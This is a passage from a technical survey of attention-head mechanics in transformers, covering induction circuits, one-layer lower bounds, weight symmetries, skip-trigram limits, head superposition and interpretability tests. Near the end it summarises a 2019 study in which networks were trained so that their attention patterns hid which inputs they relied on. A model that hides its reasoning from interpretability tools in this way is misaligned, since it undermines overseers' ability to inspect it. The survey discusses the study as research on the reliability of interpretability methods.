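where $A^{(1)}$ are the first head's attention weights. The score at a position is therefore $\beta_2$ times the attention that this position paid, one layer earlier, to copies of the current token. If $\beta_1$ is only 1, the position of the 7 gives 0.58 of its attention to "fig" and the rest to its other neighbours. Some of "fig" also leaks into the slots at "plum" and at both figs. With $\beta_2$ still at 5, the second head's weight on the 7 falls from 0.97 to 0.61, although nothing about the second head has changed.

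A cue that appears twice with different answers produces two equal scores, and the head averages the two answers. *The Transformer Cookbook* adds to each score a small term that grows with position, so the latest occurrence scores highest. When a cue has several tokens, the answer's position needs information about more than one previous token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are still enough for cues of any fixed length.

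In another two-layer circuit, the final "fig" could attend to the earlier "fig" and copy its position, 1, then attend to position 2 in the next layer. This circuit does match by content at the cue's position, so where to look for the match depends on which circuit the model has. The 2014 network with external memory similarly found an item by content and then moved one place along.

#### Evidence that trained networks use the circuit

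*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers, are enough for an induction head. As in the construction above, the first layer in the proof doesn't need to compare tokens, and the second doesn't need positional information.

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three 12-layer transformers on chains of such lookups. In all three, the first useful head connected the two tokens of each pair, but the later heads differed considerably between networks. Trained networks therefore seem more consistent in joining the pairs first than in how they use them afterward.

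A first-layer head can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what second-layer heads do. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested how much the direct path matters by recording the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors in a normal run, holding them fixed, and then removing the first layer's output. This cuts only the direct path. Accuracy fell from 99.99 to 99.98 percent, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through its effect on the second.

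In larger models, "induction head" describes a behaviour and does not guarantee this mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found the weights of large models with feed-forward layers too hard to analyse in the same way, so they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and looked for heads that, on the second pass, made the token from the first pass more likely. Using random tokens rules out a simpler kind of head, which attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. The test does not show how the head found the right position.

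### What one layer cannot do

A one-layer model can solve the version with adjacent tokens only if it is large, and the definition of "large" varies between theorems.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, measure size as the product of the number of heads $h$, the embedding dimension $m$ and the number of bits $p$ in each number. They prove that a one-layer transformer that solves the task on every sequence of length $n$ must have

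$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$, even if there are only three different tokens. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, and Bob wants one of them. Alice doesn't know which, and may send only one message, so the message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now form the sequence

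$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \ldots e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

in which the cue before the bit Bob wants is "?" and all other cues are 0. A transformer that solves the task outputs exactly the bit Bob wants. Alice knows the answers in this sequence and Bob knows the cues.

In a one-layer transformer, a head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore compute the combined contribution of her positions without knowing the cues. For each head, she sends Bob the average of her value vectors and their total weight, which takes about $hmp$ bits in total. Bob adds his own positions and computes the transformer's answer. Since he needs a message of at least $k$ bits to do this, $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to $k$. The argument fails with a second layer, because the vectors at Alice's positions then contain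 information that the first layer copied from Bob's.

Strobl and colleagues adapt this proof to lists of $n$ pairs with shuffled cues and $n$ possible answers, which raises the requirement to $hdp \ge \tfrac13\, n \log_2 n$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. They call a family of transformers "concise" if $hdp$ grows no faster than some power of $\log n$. No concise one-layer family can do the task, but a concise two-layer family can, using only one head per layer and seven coordinates.

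Neither measure counts the feed-forward layers, which could in principle be enormous. Strobl and colleagues cover these layers too, using a different proof technique taken from Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

| Result | Measure of size | Minimum for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues, sequence of length $n$ | heads × dimension × bits | proportional to $n$ |
| Strobl and colleagues, $n$ pairs | heads × dimension × bits | $\tfrac13\, n \log_2 n$ |
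| Strobl and colleagues, $n$ pairs, unlimited precision | largest of heads, dimension and feed-forward parameters | $c\,n^{\epsilon}$ for some $c, \epsilon > 0$ |

A large enough single layer can solve the task without using attention to match the cue. Strobl and colleagues construct one with a single softmax head, $2n+2$ coordinates and a large feed-forward network. The head ignores the query token and attends to every position with a weight that encodes the token there. It writes each weight into a separate coordinate at the last position, which then holds a copy of the entire sequence, and the feed-forward network looks up the answer. This construction is within a constant factor of the smallest size the lower bound allows.

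It depends on softmax weights that vary smoothly. With four or more pairs, a single layer with one hard-attention head can't do the task at any size, because which answer position scores highest can't depend on which cue came before it, as the two fig sequences illustrate.

#### Theorems and trained networks

These bounds are weak for short lists. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 147,000, so the bound of Strobl and colleagues excludes the model only for lists of roughly 30,000 pairs or more. The bound also rules out only perfect performance. A companion result gives a minimum error rate on random pairings, but that minimum never exceeds one third, even for a model of negligible size, which in practice would be wrong nearly every time.

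In their experiments, one-layer networks had trouble far below these limits. With 32 coordinates per token, one head per layer and five runs for each setting, the accuracies were:

| Pairs | Layers | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 69.8% | 38.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

For 20 pairs, the theorem requires a product of only 29, while a network with one head and 32 coordinates has a product of 512 even at 16 bits. The theorem therefore can't explain the failure at 20 pairs. Strobl and colleagues suggest that one cause is the size of the feed-forward networks, which were much smaller than the one-layer construction requires. Training difficulties are probably another cause, since networks with 200 coordinates did worse. With 20 pairs, even the best two-layer network of that width reached only 10 percent.

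#### Other ways of counting layers

Muşat derives a depth limit from a simpler model of attention, in which a position can attend only to positions that already share some information with it. This explains why the final "fig" can't find the 7 at first, since the two positions share no information until the 7's position receives a copy of "fig". But the restriction is too strict as a general rule. In the fixed skip-trigram "Israel … K → nes", the K attends to "Israel" because training has linked the two tokens in the weights. Training can't create such a link for a pairing that is new in each sequence.

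From this assumption, Muşat proves that following a chain of $D$ pairs, in which each answer is the next cue, takes at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. This is because each layer can at most triple the number of chain tokens a position has gathered. A chain of five pairs therefore needs at least three layers. For a single pair, the formula gives only one layer, so it doesn't replace the results above.

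All these limits apply to standard attention, where each first-layer key comes from one position. *Direct access attention* avoids them by placing the last two tokens side by side at every position. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports that a modified attention rule can also perform induction in one layer.

### What query-key alignment means

"Alignment" between a query vector and a key vector suggests a small angle between them, but a head doesn't compute angles. What decides the match is how far the right position outscores the others. If position $m$ holds the queried pair, the alignment at query position $i$ is

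$$\Delta_i = s_{im} - \max_{j \ne m} s_{ij} .$$

The head matches correctly when $\Delta_i$ is positive. A difference is the right measure because adding the same constant to all the scores from one position doesn't change the softmax output, so a high score on the match doesn't by itself guarantee a high attention weight.

The scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product. Take any invertible matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ by $M^{-\top} W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $M$. Then

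$$(M W_Q x_i) \cdot (M^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K x_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j .$$

Every score stays the same, and so does everything the model outputs. The query and key vectors themselves can change drastically. Suppose a head has two-dimensional vectors, the query is (1, 1), and $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10. The query becomes (10, 0.1), and the keys change as follows:

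| | Key at the match | Key at another position |
|---|---|---|
| Before: key vector | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Before: score | 2 | 1 |
| Before: cosine with the query | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| After: key vector | (0.1, 10) | (0.1, 0) |
| After: score | 2 | 1 |
| After: cosine with the query | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The head gives the match a weight of 0.73 over the other position both before and after the change, even though, judged by cosine similarity, it matches correctly before and fails badly after.

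Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosines and lengths of query and key vectors are properties of one particular choice of weights and not of the function the model computes. They apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens under this rule. As a replacement they propose

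$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\, (k_1 - k_2),$$

where the average runs over the queries that occur in practice. This is the mean squared change in score from substituting one key for the other, and $M$ cancels out of it.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one specific set of weights, whose cosines are facts about that model, but they point out that any more general claim would require showing that the cosines are stable across training runs. A cosine may still be a useful hint, but unlike the scores, which are no harder to compute, it can't establish whether a head matches.

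#### How much freedom real models have

Each head can have its own $M$. With 12 heads and 64-dimensional vectors, that leaves $12 \times 64^2$, or 49,152, directions in which the weights of one layer can change without any effect. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common design choice, reduces this number because it rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, and $M$ has to be compatible with these rotations. Grouped-query attention, also common, reduces it by making several heads share the same keys, which ties their matrices together. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), RoPE leaves 64 free directions per head in this example, or 768 in the layer. If the 12 heads also share four sets of keys, 256 remain.

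Yao and colleagues show that RoPE still allows each rotated pair of coordinates to grow or shrink by its own factor. This is enough to make cosines unreliable, and the example in the table still works if its two coordinates belong to different pairs.

The retrieval matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ have the same freedom. Replacing $W_V$ by $N W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$ changes every value vector but leaves the head's output unchanged, so a value vector must be multiplied by $W_O$ before it can be compared with anything outside the head.

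Measures built on the product of the query and key weights avoid the problem. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) uses one such measure, $\rho$, to estimate how strongly position can affect a head's scores. With RoPE, the matrix that determines the scores depends on the distance between query and key. Bento takes the change in this matrix from distance zero to each of the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, divides its squared size by the squared size of the matrix at distance zero, and averages the results to get $\rho$. If $\rho = 0$, none of these distances affects the head's scores, whatever the input.

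In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low $\rho$ tended to behave more like induction heads. The rank correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were always among the 30 percent with the lowest $\rho$. This fits the two-layer construction, in which the induction head compares tokens and does not use position. But many heads with a low $\rho$ are not induction heads, so $\rho$ can narrow the search for induction heads but not identify them.

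#### Doing without query weights

If only the product matters, a model might not need both matrices. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, trained small language models in which $W_Q$ is the identity matrix, so each head uses a fixed slice of the residual stream as its query vector. Such a model reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 9 percent more parameters outside the embeddings. Standard models reduced to about the same size in other ways had slightly higher losses of 2.955 and 2.956.

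The freedom to choose $M$ doesn't fully explain this, because $M$ can only recombine the 64 numbers in a head's query vector. It can't change which 64-number summary of the 768-dimensional stream the head computes. Making $W_Q$ the identity requires changing the coordinates of the stream and adjusting every layer that reads from or writes to the stream. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this is possible in one layer of any transformer without normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before each layer. They prove it for all layers at once only under further restrictions, such as every layer having the same weights. The models they trained meet neither condition, so the evidence for ordinary transformers is experimental.

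That evidence comes from one small-scale run per model. The model without query weights also trained with a peak learning rate more than twice as high and with halved attention scores, which may explain some of its success. It still needs queries, because the head compares a query vector with key vectors, but earlier layers have to put the right information into the right slice of the residual stream. Since this model has no learned $W_Q$, studying that matrix alone wouldn't show how the model learned to match queries to keys.

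### Right answers from diffuse attention

A positive $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee that the match gets most of the weight. Suppose the match scores 5 and every other position scores 0. Over 16 positions, the match gets

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 15} = 0.91,$$

and over 256 positions it gets $e^5/(e^5+255) = 0.37$.

The right answer still scores highest by a wide margin, because each wrong position gets a weight of 0.0025, about 148 times less than the match. If every position passes on its own token, a wrong token would have to occupy at least 149 of the other 255 positions to outscore the right one. When all the tokens are different, the model is right every time at both lengths, even though its attention is sharp at one and diffuse at the other.

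The loss is more sensitive than accuracy to how sharply a head attends, but it doesn't measure this directly either. Suppose the model chooses among the tokens in the sequence, and each token's logit is 10 times the attention it receives. The model then gives the right answer a probability of more than 0.99 over 16 positions, but only 0.13 over 256. If the logits are 30 times the attention, the probability over 256 positions also rises to more than 0.99, even though the attention weights are the same. A strong OV circuit or a large unembedding can thus make up for weakly concentrated attention, so finding out how sharply a head attends requires looking at the attention weights themselves.

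To keep the weight on the match at 0.91 over 256 positions, its score would have to rise from 5 to 7.8. In general, the match's lead has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. *The Transformer Cookbook* cites a bound showing that if the match leads every other position by $\gamma$, the softmax weights differ from hard attention by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$, summed over all $n$ positions. A lead of $\ln 8n$, or 7.6 for 256 positions, keeps this total below 1/4, which is small enough to recover an answer made of zeros and ones by rounding.

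## Correct answers without a single matching head

In the two-layer circuit, one head matches the query to a key and attends to the position that supplies the answer. A model can also produce the right output by summing the outputs of several heads, none of which finds that position by comparing it with the query. This happens even in one-layer models, whose weights are the easiest to read.

### The skip-trigram table and its bug

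Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer, attention-only model as a sum of tables. A bigram table, $W_U W_E$, gives the current token's own effect on each possible next token, and every head adds a table of fixed skip-trigrams. If the current token $b$ gives an earlier token $a$ the attention weight $A(b,a)$, and the OV entry from $a$ to a next token $c$ is $O(a,c)$, the head changes the logit of $c$ by

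$$A(b,a)\; O(a,c).$$

Neither factor contains all three tokens. The OV circuit receives the earlier token but not the current one, so it can't adapt its output to the current token. Take the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5, "at" gives it 0.4, and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay" are both 4. The logits then rise by:

| Context | mind | bay |
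|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| keep … at | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and often found them, though they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall.

Fixed skip-trigrams can also look like recall. In many vocabularies, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". The model completes a name from its context, much as an induction head would, but the link between "R" and " Ralph" is stored in the weights.

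### Four strings that no skip-trigram can predict

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that a one-layer model can do more than any set of skip-trigrams. His example has only four strings:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth. After an A, the answer is T if C appears and F if D appears. After a B, the answers are reversed. A, B, C and D each appear in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F, so no earlier letter alone helps predict the answer.

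Adding skip-trigrams together doesn't help either. Let $g(x)$ be the amount by which an earlier letter $x$ favours T over F when the current letter is Q, and let $b$ be the contribution of Q itself. The four strings require

$$g(A)+g(C)+b>0, \qquad g(B)+g(D)+b>0,$$
$$g(A)+g(D)+b<0, \qquad g(B)+g(C)+b<0.$$

The sum of the first two left-hand sides is positive and the sum of the last two is negative, yet both sums contain exactly the same terms.

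A single layer with two heads solves the task. Shlegeris used attention scores of plus and minus 100,000, but 5 is enough:

| Letter | Head 1: score from Q | Head 1: output | Head 2: score from Q | Head 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | nothing | 5 | nothing |
| B | 5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 gives C a weight of 0.99 and promotes T. Head 2 gives A a weight of 0.99 and C less than 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing. On BCQ the heads switch roles, and head 2 promotes F. The score between Q and C is always 0, but C's weight changes because a high score for B in head 1, or for A in head 2, takes attention away from it.

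Without the softmax, the contradiction above would also apply to the model. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) proves that one layer of linear attention, which has no softmax, can exactly represent any sum of pairwise effects of the form $f(a,b)\,w_a$, provided the embedding has as many dimensions as there are tokens. This is the same factored form as in the skip-trigram table, so it has the same bug. The paper proposes a different attention module for interactions among three or more tokens.

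Shlegeris also describes how competition might matter in ordinary text. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles would make predictions worse in Python code, where the same nouns may occur. To avoid this, it could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it does. Someone reading its largest skip-trigrams would find the nouns but miss that Python keywords suppress them.

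### What Olah conceded and what remains in dispute

Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, welcomed the example and said he hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. But he regards the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams, so the term still describes the parts that compete. He compares them to proteins, each of which binds to a target with a certain strength. A protein that binds more strongly can block another, but the list of binding strengths is still correct.

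The framework paper had already partly separated the two issues. If a researcher records the attention weights on a text and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, so adding up the heads' contributions is exact for that text. This sum doesn't show how the weights would change if another token were added.

The disagreement is about whether a person who has read the tables understands the model, not about the mathematics. Shlegeris argues that one token's score can be understood only in relation to the other scores and to which tokens occur together in the data. In the four strings, for instance, A and B never appear together, and the circuit relies on that. Olah is more worried about explanations that fit a narrow set of inputs and fail elsewhere. He once found neat patterns in how a language model handled arithmetic expressions, but then saw that the components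 mostly did other things on the full training data.

The example supports each of them on a different point. The four strings alone are not enough to tell what the model does with ABCQ. The table of scores shows that head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to A, and neither promotes anything. But understanding why A has a score of −5 in head 1 requires knowing that the head should act only when B is absent.

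How closely trained language models resemble sets of skip-trigrams is a separate, empirical question. Shlegeris reports an informal attempt to measure this, in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a one-layer model only fairly well.

### Attention-head superposition and its correction

The "keep" bug has a remedy that also depends on competition, but researchers at the AI company Anthropic first mistook that remedy for something else. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer transformers trained on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigrams were all "OV-incoherent", meaning that several tokens attend to the same earlier token but each needs a different output, as "in" and "at" do with "keep".

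When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The team called this attention-head superposition, by analogy with networks that store more features than they have neurons, spreading each feature over several neurons. They warned that studying a head in isolation could mislead.

Two months later, after studying a simpler model with two heads, the team had worked out the algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) shows that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams. With the "keep" phrases in place of the original number tokens, it works as follows:

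| Context | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | attends to "in", raises "mind" | attends to "keep", writes nothing | "mind" |
| keep … at | attends to "at", raises "bay" | attends to "keep", writes nothing | "bay" |
| "in" without "keep" | attends to "in", raises "mind" | attends to "in", lowers "mind" | nothing |
| "at" without "keep" | attends to "at", raises "bay" | attends to "at", lowers "bay" | nothing |

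Head 0 always predicts the final token of the skip-trigram from the current token, such as "mind" from "in", and head 1 cancels that prediction unless "keep" is present. They are sometimes called a copying head and a negative copying head, although head 0 doesn't copy its input here. Since head 0's output depends only on the current token, the bigram table of an ordinary transformer could do the same job. The scheme relies on all the skip-trigrams sharing their first token.

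This circuit would mislead anyone looking for a single head that finds "keep" and supplies "mind". Only head 1 attends to "keep", and it contributes nothing when it does. Head 0 supplies "mind" without ever attending to "keep". Removing head 1 would leave every answer intact on phrases that contain "keep", so the head would seem useless to a researcher who tested only those phrases. Head 1 matters only in texts without "keep", where it stops the model from predicting "mind" after every "in".

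Trained models were less tidy, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams. Even so, Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, because the models had divided the task in a way the researchers had not thought of, rather than squeezing many circuits into too few heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents a toy model that better fits the term "superposition". The model had to reproduce the combined output of five artificial heads with two heads. Each artificial head had its own sparse attention pattern and sparse OV circuit, and the model could use only linear combinations of these patterns and circuits. The five heads ended up in a regular geometric arrangement like those seen in neuron superposition. This effect mostly disappeared when the OV circuits were dense.

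### Outputs that depend on unattended tokens

The same update cites a follow-up by Greenspan and Wynroe in which every sequence ends in 0, so the current token is always the same and the bug above can't arise. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones. Each of the ten unordered pairs of signals, counting doubles such as 3 and 3, has its own output.

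A one-layer model with two heads learned the task perfectly. Each head had a strict ranking of the signals and attended to the highest-ranking one present. The first head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, so together they always covered both signals.

The orders also carry information about tokens that a head doesn't attend to. If the first head attends to a 3, there can be no 2 in the sequence, or it would have attended to that. Its OV circuit can therefore leave out the pair {2, 3}. For a sequence with a 3 and a 4, the heads promote:

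- first head, attending to 3: {3, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}
- second head, attending to 4: {4, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 4}

Only {3, 4} is on both lists, so it gets the highest logit. Neither head's output identifies the answer on its own, and neither attention pattern shows which absent tokens affected the output.

A single head with at least four dimensions could solve the task by attending equally to both signals. Each signal would add 3 to its own double and 2 to every other pair that contains it. For a 3 and a 4, averaging gives {3, 4} a value of 2, {3, 3} and {4, 4} 1.5 each, and every other pair at most 1. The heads in the trained model had five dimensions, so this simpler solution was available, but the model learned the preference orders instead. A researcher who knows the simplest circuit for a task therefore still has to check whether the model uses it.

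### Indirect objects in one layer

Indirect object identification is a common test in research on language models. In "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appeared only once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must output the other name.

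With a single head, a one-layer model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent. A head that raises the logit of every name it attends to can't also lower the logit of the one that comes twice. With two heads, accuracy was 100 percent. The first head attended about equally to the first two names and raised both. The output of the second pointed mainly in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect one. In the sum,

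$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct},$$

the wrong name cancels out. The division is not quite this clean, since the second head's output also had a component along the sum of the two names.

Adhikari relates the result to Shlegeris's argument on the grounds that skip-trigrams can't solve the task. That is true if they ignore position, because a name would need a higher logit for one occurrence than for none or two. But if they use position, a model could add the names in the first two places and subtract the name in the third. The right name would then score 1 and all the others 0, without any comparison between names or competition for attention.

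The second head's attention looks more like matching. On average, it gave half its weight to the repeated name and most of the rest to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. But in a single layer, a name's score depends only on the name and its position. When John comes first and Mary second, the ratio between the weights on those two words must be the same whichever name is repeated.

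A fixed ranking of the names could produce such averages. Suppose that, before the softmax normalises them, John's weight is 100 times Mary's and the third place multiplies any name's weight by ten:

| Names in order | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mary John John | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| John Mary John | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
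| Mary John Mary | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

In the first two rows, the second name is repeated and the head's average weights are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. In the last two rows, the first name is repeated and the average weights are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. On average, the head seems to find the name that isn't repeated, but in every sequence it just attends to John. Checking the attention on individual sequences would show whether the trained head works like this.

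The perfect score is also weak evidence that a model would handle new names. The six names gave 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so a model could have learned something specific to each pair.

Adhikari trained a second model with two layers and one head in each. It also solved the task but relied on a different kind of connection between layers. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 percent, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93 percent. Removing it from the keys, the route that the induction circuit depends on, reduced accuracy by only 27 percent.

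### Absence rules in GPT-2 small

Shlegeris's off switch was hypothetical, but there is now evidence of something similar in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The team then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active.

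Many features follow skip-trigram-like rules. One first-layer feature, for example, is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 such rules per feature described most features fairly well, though the fit was worse in later layers.

An absence rule also requires that a certain token not appear. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. For example, suppose "://" has an attention score of 3 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The attention weight on "://" is then 0.50. Adding one token with a score of 5 reduces that weight to 0.11, although the score of "://" is still 3.

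Friedman and colleagues looked for such cases by taking each feature's strongest rule and searching for a distractor, a token feature that gets a higher attention score and pushes the output the other way. They describe distractors as common even in the first layer, but their figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Between 5 and 25 percent of the texts that fitted a rule also contained its distractor.

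The search uses only the weights, so the team also tested the effect directly on first-layer features. They put one to four copies of a distractor word in front of texts that activated a feature, and each added copy lowered the activation further. This is causal evidence that the distractors suppress features, at least in the first layer and for texts altered this way.

Absence rules are easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts show web addresses, and nothing in them suggests that "twitter" matters. Breaking a single attention score into its parts has a similar limitation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, and note that it doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, which also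 depends on the scores of all the competing positions. They had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

### Features spread over several heads

In the toy models, researchers knew the task and could work out which heads shared it. For a real language model, they have to infer this. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for single layers of an 18-layer transformer. The substitute has 100,000 features, and each moves between positions according to its own weighted mix of the attention patterns of the layer's heads.

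When every feature had to use just one head, reaching the same error usually took two to four times as many active features. These features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

Sharing also seems to extend across layers. Layers 4 and 10 both contained clear induction heads, and an autoencoder trained on their value vectors together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

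Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary and call the first a moderate update in favour of attention superposition. Some advantage for mixed heads was expected whatever the model does, because a description with more freedom generally fits better. This explains less easily why the single-head features were of poorer quality. But induction features relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and several features often used nearly the same mix of heads. In-context recall may therefore be one of the less scattered functions, carried out by a small group of heads.

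### Judging a head on its own

When several heads share the matching, disabling one and seeing whether the answer changes is a less reliable test of what that head does. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They then removed the information that "Sally" is an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the heads involved, so that these heads could no longer use it for matching. The model named other aunts instead, but only when the change was made to between 3 and 10 percent of all its heads. When the team held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, disabling one head could leave the answer unchanged even if that head had been supplying it.

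A head can also have several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head that earlier work on the same model had linked to measuring the width of lines of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Tests on line breaks alone would have identified one real function and missed the other two. By contrast, a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions seemed to have a single, more general function, which was to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant.

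On a recall task, it is better to start by measuring what each head adds to the logit of every candidate answer, including the wrong ones, than by looking at the attention pattern, since a head may contribute by cancelling another. The test sequences should include some in which the queried pair is missing, because these show what a head like the one that attends to "keep" does. If removing a head changes nothing, the next step is to remove it together with others, since it may still play a part.

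## Testing matching and retrieval separately

For each test sequence, a researcher can record which position a head gave the most weight and whether the model's output was correct. The position and the output can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations, and each combination has more than one possible cause.

| Most attention on | Output | Obvious reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
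| the right position | right | The head matches and retrieves | Training stored the pairing in the weights, or another head supplies the answer |
| the right position | wrong | Matching works and retrieval fails | The head retrieves the answer, but other components override it |
| a wrong position | right | Another head does the lookup | An earlier layer moved the answer to that position, the attended position adds nothing to the output, or the model guessed |
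| a wrong position | wrong | Matching fails | An earlier head failed to copy the cue to the answer's position |

The network that Singh and colleagues studied belongs in the first row late in its training. It attended to the right label and copied it, but only for pairings it had stored during training, so testing it on new pairings reveals this limitation.

When the attention is right but the output is wrong, the researcher can multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix. If this raises the logit of the correct answer, 7, more than that of any other answer, but the model outputs 3, the head has retrieved the 7 and the error comes from another part of the model.

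When the head attends to the wrong position and the model gives the wrong answer, that answer can help show whether retrieval failed too. Suppose the sequence is "fig 7, plum 3, fig" and the head attends to the 3. An output of 3 suggests that retrieval worked, but on the wrong position. An output of 9, which is nowhere in the sequence, suggests that retrieval also failed.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to produce correct outputs while attending very little to the relevant input tokens. The networks read a sequence with a recurrent encoder and then attended to the encoder's vectors while writing the output. A training penalty discouraged attention to the one input token that each output token depended on. In a task that required reversing the sequence, attention on that token fell from 94.1 to 0.01 percent,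 but accuracy only fell from 100 to 99.8 percent. Networks that gave every position equal weight scored 88.1 percent, so the penalised ones weren't just averaging their input. Some of them attended instead to vectors one or two positions away, to which the encoder had already carried the information. The result for plain copying is less convincing, because the penalised networks scored 92.9 percent, slightly below the 93.8 percent for networks with equal weights.

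The lower layers of a transformer can also move information from one position to another, so a later head that attends to "plum" may be retrieving information about "fig".

### Scoring heads by their attention

A head's score is its average attention to the right position over many sequences. Gonon and colleagues, for example, tracked previous-token and induction scores during training. The score depends on the text used to measure it. Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens, while Luger and colleagues used ordinary text and computed the induction score as the average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

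In ordinary text, a head that favours nearby tokens can appear to match content whenever the matching pair happens to be close. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the attention on a matching position by the head's average attention at the same distance, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. In the language model Mistral-7B, nearly every head with a strong preference after a one-token match had a stronger one after a longer match, as one would expect of heads that compare content.

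These induction scores count only exact repetitions, so they miss matches based on sound. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made such a match. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The scores also don't measure what a head writes, so a head with a perfect score may contribute nothing to the answer.

### Reading the weights

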